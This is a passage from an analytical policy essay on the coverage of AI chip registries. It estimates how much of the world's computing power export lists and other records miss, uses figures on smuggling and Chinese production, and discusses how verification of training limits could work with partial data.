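The World B figure is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, and the World A figure assumes the same mix of models. The two figures differ by almost 400,000 H100e, enough for six clusters that could each reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

An auditor who read every Nvidia invoice and visited every chip on the list would find the same evidence in both worlds. That evidence cannot establish that the registry is complete for all AI chips in World A, because it would equally support that conclusion in World B, where 600,000 more chips are missing.

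Estimates from outside Nvidia help distinguish between the scenarios, but not very precisely. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and calls its own ranges for Huawei's chips "relatively unprincipled". It estimates 200,000 Huawei chips for each quarter of 2025, which suggests that its analysts spread an annual total evenly over the year.

Nvidia's sales are weak evidence of Huawei's output, because Chinese companies would probably buy fewer Nvidia chips if Huawei made more. But this evidence is hard to use. Epoch AI estimates that sales of Nvidia's H20 fell from 153,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to 17,000 in the third. The United States had begun requiring licences for the H20 in April, which could have caused the fall, but an analyst with only Nvidia's records might conclude that Chinese companies had switched to Huawei. To separate the two causes, the analyst would need to know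 how many chips Chinese companies wanted and how many Huawei could supply, which Nvidia's records don't show.

### Measuring coverage

How much of a population a registry contains can be written as a fraction:

coverage = computing power of the covered chips in the registry ÷ computing power of all covered chips.

The registry supplies only the numerator of the coverage fraction. A registered chip counts only if it belongs to the population in question, so an H100 in France adds nothing to coverage of the chips in China.

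Weighting chips by computing power can change a list's coverage a good deal. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 3.8 million AI chips in 2024, including 963,000 H20s. A list that left out every H20 would cover 75% of those chips by number but 96% by computing power.

To score the imaginary Nvidia list, one needs the computing power of Nvidia's exports since 2024. "Exports" here means chips delivered for use outside the United States, even if they went there directly from Taiwan. The total has to be inferred in several steps:

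| Step | Calculation | Result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips outside the United States | 28% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 | 5.6 million |
| Remove chips made by Chinese companies | 5.6 million − 0.9 million | 4.7 million |
| Remove chips sold before 2024 | 8% less | 4.3 million |
| Keep only Nvidia's | Between 67% and 100% of the rest | 2.9–4.3 million |

The 28% comes from Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, and the 0.9 million from ChinaTalk. The third step assumes that American companies' exports are spread over time the same way as world sales. In the last step, 67% is Nvidia's share of everything the four American designers have sold since 2024. It would also be Nvidia's share of exports if all four exported the same proportion of their chips. If Google, Amazon and AMD kept all their chips in the United States, Nvidia's share of exports would be 100%. The table below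 uses the midpoint, 3.6 million H100e.

The total for China combines three estimates: about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia's official sales since 2022, about 660,000 from smuggled chips, and about 900,000 from chips made by Chinese companies. The first two estimates are from Epoch AI. The sum is roughly 2 million H100e, or 10% of the world stock, which matches China's share in the customs analysis. AMD's sales to China would add only about 100,000. The Nvidia list shows 1.5 million H20s going to China since the start of 2024, equal to about 220,000 H100e.

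| Population | Size (H100e) | Part in the registry (H100e) | Coverage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's exports since 2024 | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 100% | True by assumption |
| All makers' exports since 2024 | 4.3 million | 3.6 million | 84% | Inferred; could be 67–100% |
| All AI chips in China | 2.0 million | 0.22 million | 11% | Sum of published estimates |
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 20 million | 3.6 million | 18% | Inferred; could be 14–22% |

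The second row assumes that Chinese companies export almost no AI chips. Epoch AI has found no evidence of significant Ascend sales outside China.

All four rows describe the same flawless list, but its coverage falls from 100% to 18% because the population grows to include American data centres, other makers and older chips. In the last row, about 16 million H100e are outside the list, more than four times the amount on it.

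The China row depends on Huawei's output. In World A, China has about 0.4 million fewer H100e than in the table, so the list's coverage is 14% instead of 11%, even though the list's entries are the same.

The row also counts only chips listed as exports to China. Many smuggled chips were probably exported lawfully to another country first, so they are listed too, under Malaysia or Singapore. If all 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips are listed, the list includes 44% of China's computing power, or between 32% and 63% across Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling. But at the central estimate, three-quarters of the listed computing power in China would appear under another country, and officials could not tell from the list which chips had gone on to China.

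The list starts in 2024, so it also leaves out about 180,000 H100e of Nvidia's earlier official sales to China. These sales include the A800s and H800s, along with some A100s sold before the first export controls. Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers bought 10–20% of all A100s in that period.

### Does Nvidia's large share make up for the gap?

Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the computing power that the five largest designers sold in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. A registry of Nvidia's exports would cover less than that share, because the 65.5% includes chips that Nvidia sold in the United States. It would also omit the other four designers' chips, which came to 1.56 million H100e in that quarter alone.

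Scaling up the Nvidia figures would not give a reliable total, because the missing chips are not distributed like the listed ones. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold H20s with a total computing power of about 2,600 H100e. If these were 65.5% of what China obtained, the total would be about 3,900 H100e. Huawei alone sold 132,000 H100e that quarter, 34 times that estimate.

The gap in coverage would probably become less random once a rule took effect, because a company planning a forbidden training run could avoid Nvidia's export list by renting TPUs, buying Ascends or looking for old A100s.

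Officials could add AMD and Google, which would raise the share of the five designers' fourth-quarter sales to 92%. To get the full benefit, they would need all three companies' complete sales and production records, because export records would omit many of Google's TPUs. With those records from 2024 onwards, the registry would contain about 83% of the world stock at the end of 2025. These chips would still be missing:

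| Missing chips | Computing power (H100e) | What officials would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sold before 2024 | 1.6 million | An inventory of existing chips |
| Amazon's, since 2024 | 1.1 million | Amazon's production records |
| Huawei's, since 2024 | 0.7 million | Access to Chinese plants |

Amazon's records would raise coverage to about 89%. Recruiting more American designers after that would help little, because their current production records contain no Ascend chips and their old sales records identify the first buyer of an A100 but not its present owner.

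Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat tracking new chips and finding existing ones as separate tasks. If every new chip enters a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when an agreement begins, because nobody can add to the hidden stock later. But if inspectors skip that search, they will monitor only the computing power that owners choose to show them.

### Uses that do not require completeness

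A partial registry can still prove a minimum, because every confirmed entry is a real chip and finding more chips can only raise the total. If inspectors check a random sample of the Nvidia list and are confident that at least 99% of its entries are true, the minimum falls from 3.6 million H100e to about 3.56 million. It would be lower if the false entries were mostly for the most powerful chips.

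This makes the registry better at proving violations than compliance. Suppose an agreement limits a country to 500,000 H100e. If inspectors confirm 600,000 from a partial list, the country has broken the limit, and any chips missing from the list would only add to the excess. If they confirm 400,000, the country might be within the limit or far above it.

Tracing a seized chip to its first buyer requires only that chip's entry, so the list doesn't need to include Ascends or TPUs. If customs officers find an unlisted H100 in a Shanghai warehouse, Nvidia may have sold it inside the United States or before 2024, or the export list may have a gap. Adding the company's domestic and older sales to the list would rule out the first two explanations.

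Officials can also use a partial list to find false statements. Megaspeed's sites had about 50,000 fewer GPUs than the company had imported. Finding this gap required comparing the company's purchases with the equipment on site, but it didn't require a count of other companies' chips.

A list of the chips in a single building can be enough to check how they are used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records how its chips have been used and inspectors verify the record. The operator has to account for enough chip-hours that the remainder would be too small for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 H100s running for a year provide 87.6 million chip-hours. At half of peak speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for about 94% of the total to rule one out.

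This method needs a complete list, but only of the chips in one building, where inspectors can count them. Counting those chips more carefully would not rule out a training run split between buildings. Two such data centres could each leave 3 million chip-hours unexplained, which is too few for the forbidden run at either site but enough when combined. If developers can train one model across both sites, inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours, and they can include only the sites they know about.

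### What officials should say about a partial registry

An official who calls a registry "complete" should say which makers, models, places and dates it is complete for. For the imaginary Nvidia list, a careful statement might read:

> This registry lists every H20, H100, H200, B200 and B300 that Nvidia delivered to buyers outside the United States between 1 January 2024 and 31 December 2025. We compared it with TSMC's packaging records. The registry gives each chip's first destination, but we have not confirmed where the chips are now.

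The registry names the models it covers, so readers can see that it leaves out gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which American export controls also cover. Comparing the registry with TSMC's records gives readers a reason to believe that it is complete for the models it names. Each entry records a chip's first delivery, so it remains true even if the chip is later smuggled to China.

If the official gives a percentage, it needs a population and a unit, as in "The registry contains an estimated 18% of the world's AI computing power." That claim is clear enough for others to challenge. "The registry is 96% complete" is unclear because the same list might contain only 75% of the chips, as the H20 example shows.

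Officials should be especially careful with the phrase "all known chips". If they know about chips mainly through the registry, the registry will contain nearly all the chips they know about, no matter how many others it leaves out.

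## Estimating the missing chips and deciding how many matter

To find out how much a registry leaves out, officials have to compare it with evidence from somewhere else. The simplest comparison is a subtraction:

uncounted remainder = chips made − chips destroyed − chips registered.

The estimate of missing chips is usually a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can be larger than the estimate itself. Suppose designers have made 20 million H100e, give or take 10%, owners have destroyed none, and the registry contains 19.5 million. That leaves 0.5 million missing, give or take 2 million. The registry could be complete or missing 2.5 million H100e. To notice a gap of 100,000 H100e this way, officials would need to know world production to within 0.5%. The IAEA had the same difficulty with South Africa's uranium.

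### What the factories could have made

Most AI chips need a logic die, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI estimates how much of each input Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2025, when they sold roughly 10 million H100e. The last column of the table shows how much more computing power someone could have made from the remaining supply, at the same computing power per unit of input.

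| Component | Used by the four designers | Left over | Possible extra chips (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 90% | 90 million |
| TSMC's advanced packaging | 87% | 13% | 1.5 million |
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 10% | 1.1 million |

Memory gives the tightest upper limit on the number of missing chips, at about 1.1 million H100e. The wafer figure is too loose to be useful because most of those wafers became phone and computer processors. Much of the leftover memory probably has an ordinary explanation too. According to Epoch AI, the leftovers include supplies that went to other chip designers, stockpiles, unused capacity and errors in the model. We can't use the leftovers to distinguish an undercount of Nvidia's sales from a secret chip maker.

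In the last quarter of 2024, the share of high-bandwidth memory that the four designers did not use rose to about 38%, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before American controls began. Packagers could turn that memory into chips a year or more later, so the limit for 2025 is too low unless officials add the stockpile. The limit also leaves out chips that use slower memory, such as Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

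Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking its own sales estimates as one use of this data. The check works best for catching overestimates, because if the sales estimates were much too high, the four designers would have needed more components than the world produced. Epoch AI puts the chance of that in 2025 at roughly zero for packaging and 5% for memory. Its supply figures are also uncertain. Its quarterly estimates of TSMC's most advanced wafers are 4–13% above those of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

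Component records also cover unsold chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses. These are enough for ten clusters of 64,000 chips but are not included in the total of 20 million H100e sold.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

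These figures are in H100e, not chips. Epoch AI equates Google's 5 million H100e with about a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million H100e. The Chinese figure also seems to be in H100e, because Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s and so can't own only 1.12 million chips. The difference matters to anyone planning a search, because 3.36 million H100e could be about 1.3 million B200s or 3.4 million H100s.

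"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did. It divided its estimate of total sales among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, without following individual chips. It leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total, so it must have counted them under some other owner. The 15.7 million H100e, or 78% of the total, therefore have a probable owner but not necessarily a known location.

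Coverage of locations is far lower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has identified facilities holding about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimates that a list of reported AI clusters covers 10–20% of world capacity, and treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound. That list also comes from Epoch AI, so the similar percentage is not independent confirmation.

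Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit may be too low because Epoch AI's total leaves out chip families that could account for as many as 2 million more H100e, as well as unsold stock. But the unaccounted-for chips are probably spread among many owners, so the largest hidden cluster would be much smaller than their total.

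Satellite images can help find large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, and that detection weakens sharply below that size. This conclusion rests on a single study of a program that classifies satellite images. In the study's test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish the exact cut-off, since a program that finds half of such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public researchers. If an owner is deliberately hiding a site, however, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can confidently rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

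How much the missing chips matter depends on the training limit. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but a little over two days to reach 10²⁴.

### Trade records from both ends

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, both countries' customs offices should record it, so their totals should roughly agree. Epoch AI compared the totals in September 2026 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the $3.2 billion gap consistent with chip smuggling.

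Some gap is normal in such comparisons. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and two countries may classify the same goods differently or disagree about the destination of goods that pass through a third port. Freight can't explain a sixfold difference, but shipments through a third port might explain a good part of it. The records also count servers rather than AI chips.

Two cases in Epoch AI's smuggling study provide prices for roughly converting the value of the trade gap into computing power. The alleged Supermicro diversion involved about 141,000 H100e for $2.5 billion, and the black-market sales that the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 involved about 44,000 for $1 billion. At those prices, $3.2 billion of servers would contain between 140,000 and 180,000 H100e, about a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling. Adding the two figures would risk double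 counting, because the same chips may be in both. The trade gap is more useful as a check on Epoch AI's estimate, since customs totals do not depend on what journalists and prosecutors uncover.

A single find can confirm that a route exists. In November 2026, a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte matched its serial numbers to a sale to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said that it had the required permits and that the buyer had agreed not to resell to restricted destinations. Because the company already had a record of the sale, the find showed that the chips' location was wrong, not that they were missing from the records.

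Adding up such finds gives a minimum count. The research group C4ADS (2026) counted diverted chips that public documents and trade data explicitly mention over a six-month period, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

### Two estimates of China's computing power

ChinaTalk published two estimates of the computing power available to Chinese companies, by analysts who did not share their results until both had finished. One counted supply and the other demand. ChinaTalk's supply estimate has four parts:

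| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total range runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends. If the four errors are independent, the real 90% range is narrower, because the errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction.

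ChinaTalk's demand estimate also came to 2.8 million, though it quotes the supply estimate as 2.7 million. ChinaTalk calculated that serving users and businesses keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock, which requires about 431,000 H100e if chips in service are busy 55% of the time. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then divided this total by 0.2, assuming that only 20% of China's whole stock is in use at a given moment.

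The two results are almost identical, but this is weak evidence that either is right. The demand estimate would be 5.6 million H100e if 10% of the stock were in use, and 1.9 million if 30% were. Any assumed share between about 12% and 31% would have put it inside the range of the supply estimate. That covers most of the plausible range of 10% to 30%, so the estimates were likely to agree whatever the true figure was.

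The last step also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests and training runs. The average load is about 271,000 H100e, which is the 237,000 for users plus about 34,000 for training if the year's training is spread evenly over every hour. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 1.4 million, half of the published figure.

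The estimates may not cover the same chips either. The supply total includes about 1 million H100e rented abroad, while the demand article describes its result as China's chip stock. Without the rented chips, supply falls to 1.8 million. A reader of the supply article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2025, but this doesn't settle the matter. The figure equals 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit.

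Agreement between estimates is even weaker evidence when they share a source. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e and Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 are each well within the other's range. But ChinaTalk started from the Center for a New American Security's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about the number of dealers and their sales largely from the same study. If that study assumed too many dealers, both later estimates are likely to be too high even though they agree.

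Close agreement between two estimates can be misleading, because shared assumptions can bring the estimates closer together while making their average less accurate. Suppose two estimates are each typically off by 30%. If their errors are independent, the estimates will typically differ by about 42%, and their average will be off by 21%. If they share most of their assumptions, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they will differ by only 19%, but their average will be off by 28%.

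### Estimating the missing chips from two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch suggests what share of the lake's fish were in the first. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists.

Suppose officials have a list of 60 AI clusters from sales records and a list of 50 from electricity records, and that 30 clusters are on both. The electricity list contains half of the clusters on the sales list. If it also contains half of all the clusters in the country, there must be 100:

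estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100.

Together the lists name 80 different clusters, so about 20 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a cluster on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Deliberately hidden clusters break this assumption, because an owner who keeps a cluster out of one set of records will probably try to keep it out of the other. Take a country with 60 open clusters, each with an 80% chance of being on either list, and 40 hidden ones with a 10% chance:

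| | Open | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that exist | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Expected on the sales list | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Expected on the electricity list | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Expected on both | 38.4 | 0.4 | 38.8 |

The formula gives 52 × 52 ÷ 38.8, or about 70 clusters. The lists name about 65, so officials would conclude that they were missing 5 clusters when they were missing 35. If the hidden clusters had no chance of being on either list, their number could double without changing the estimate.

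Epoch AI did not use this method for smuggling, perhaps because its case data are a poor fit. It lists twelve cases of diversion and six of resale, with five cases on both lists. The formula would give 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 cases in total, only one more than the 13 already known. Yet Epoch AI's central assumption is that only a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The overlap is large because some of the same reporting described both how the chips left lawful trade and how dealers sold them. The method also needs reliable matches, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips in the *Financial Times* report are also in the Supermicro case.

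Inspectors could make one list independent by choosing buildings at random, but they would need to visit too many. If 20 hidden clusters were spread among 100,000 buildings, inspectors who visited 1,000 of them would most likely find none.

### How large a gap a policy can tolerate

Whatever method they use, officials will be left with a remainder that they can't locate. It matters if one violator could gather enough of it to defeat the policy's aim. The largest tolerable remainder is therefore

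tolerable remainder = computing power that defeats the aim ÷ largest share of the remainder one violator could gather.

The table is based on two assumptions: the world stock is 20 million H100e, and a violator could gather a tenth of the missing chips. The limit of 100,000 chips corresponds roughly to the maximum speed that Aguirre would allow a single AI system. The table uses it as a limit on how many chips one owner may hold unmonitored.

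| Policy | What defeats the aim | Tolerable remainder | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 16 H100e | 17 H100e | 170 H100e | 99.999% |
| Limit of 100,000 H100e | Just over 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e | 95% |
| Export control meant to raise costs | Smuggled chips that cost little more than lawful ones | No fixed amount | No fixed share |

The first row may be too strict, since 17 H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed would need almost four years to reach the treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. If officials were confident of discovering any secret training run within three months, a violator would need about 256 H100e to reach that threshold in time, and the tolerable remainder would be 2,560. That would still require a registry covering 99.99% of the world's computing power. About a million H100e are currently unaccounted for, nearly 400 times the tolerable remainder.

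The same million is about the most that the higher limit allows. Officials could worry less about it if they knew the missing chips were scattered, but should worry much more if a government might be collecting them. If one violator could gather the whole remainder, the registry would need to cover 99.5%. The required coverage also rises as the stock grows. With the 50 million H100e projected for the start of 2027, a remainder of 1 million would be only 2% of the total, so the registry would need to cover 98%.

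An export control meant to raise costs doesn't suddenly fail once a certain number of chips are missing. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At double the price, a Chinese company with $1 billion to spend gets half as many chips, so the control has had an effect even if none of those chips are in the registry. If smuggled chips cost no more than lawful ones, the control would be failing even with a nearly complete registry. Prices are therefore a better measure of this policy than coverage is. But if the government also wants to limit China's total computing power, every smuggled chip adds to that total, whatever its price.

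### Partial checks and near-total assurance

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argues that a check can be valuable even if people can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. Avellar recommends combining cheap checks with expensive ones, such as using signals from the chips to decide where to send inspectors. This suits an agency with few staff. Avellar also expects that methods developed for export controls could later help monitor international agreements, so governments would gain experience with them before they needed certainty.

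A pause is a harder test, because a single successful violation might defeat it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. They propose six largely independent layers of verification and limit their study to uses of thousands of chips for several months. Three of the layers rely on people instead of devices: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These could be ready soonest and apply to hidden sites too, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The layers' combined effectiveness depends heavily on whether they really are independent. Three methods that each have a 50% chance of finding a site will together find it 88% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but only 50% if they all fail on the same sites.

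Counting chips does not work for the smallest clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100e to develop about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Although he supports a very strict pause, he makes a case for partial enforcement. He guesses that making such research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave, but he calls these numbers speculative.

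Partial checks are much more likely to catch a violator who needs many chips. Suppose each secret purchase of 16 H100s carries a 1% risk of exposure. Buying the 64 needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year takes four purchases, with a 4% chance of discovery. Buying the 64,000 needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year takes 4,000 purchases, which makes discovery practically certain. So if a pause sets a high limit, individually weak checks might together provide close to the assurance it needs. This reasoning fails for a government that makes its own chips, because it doesn't need to buy them. Inspectors would need access to its factories.
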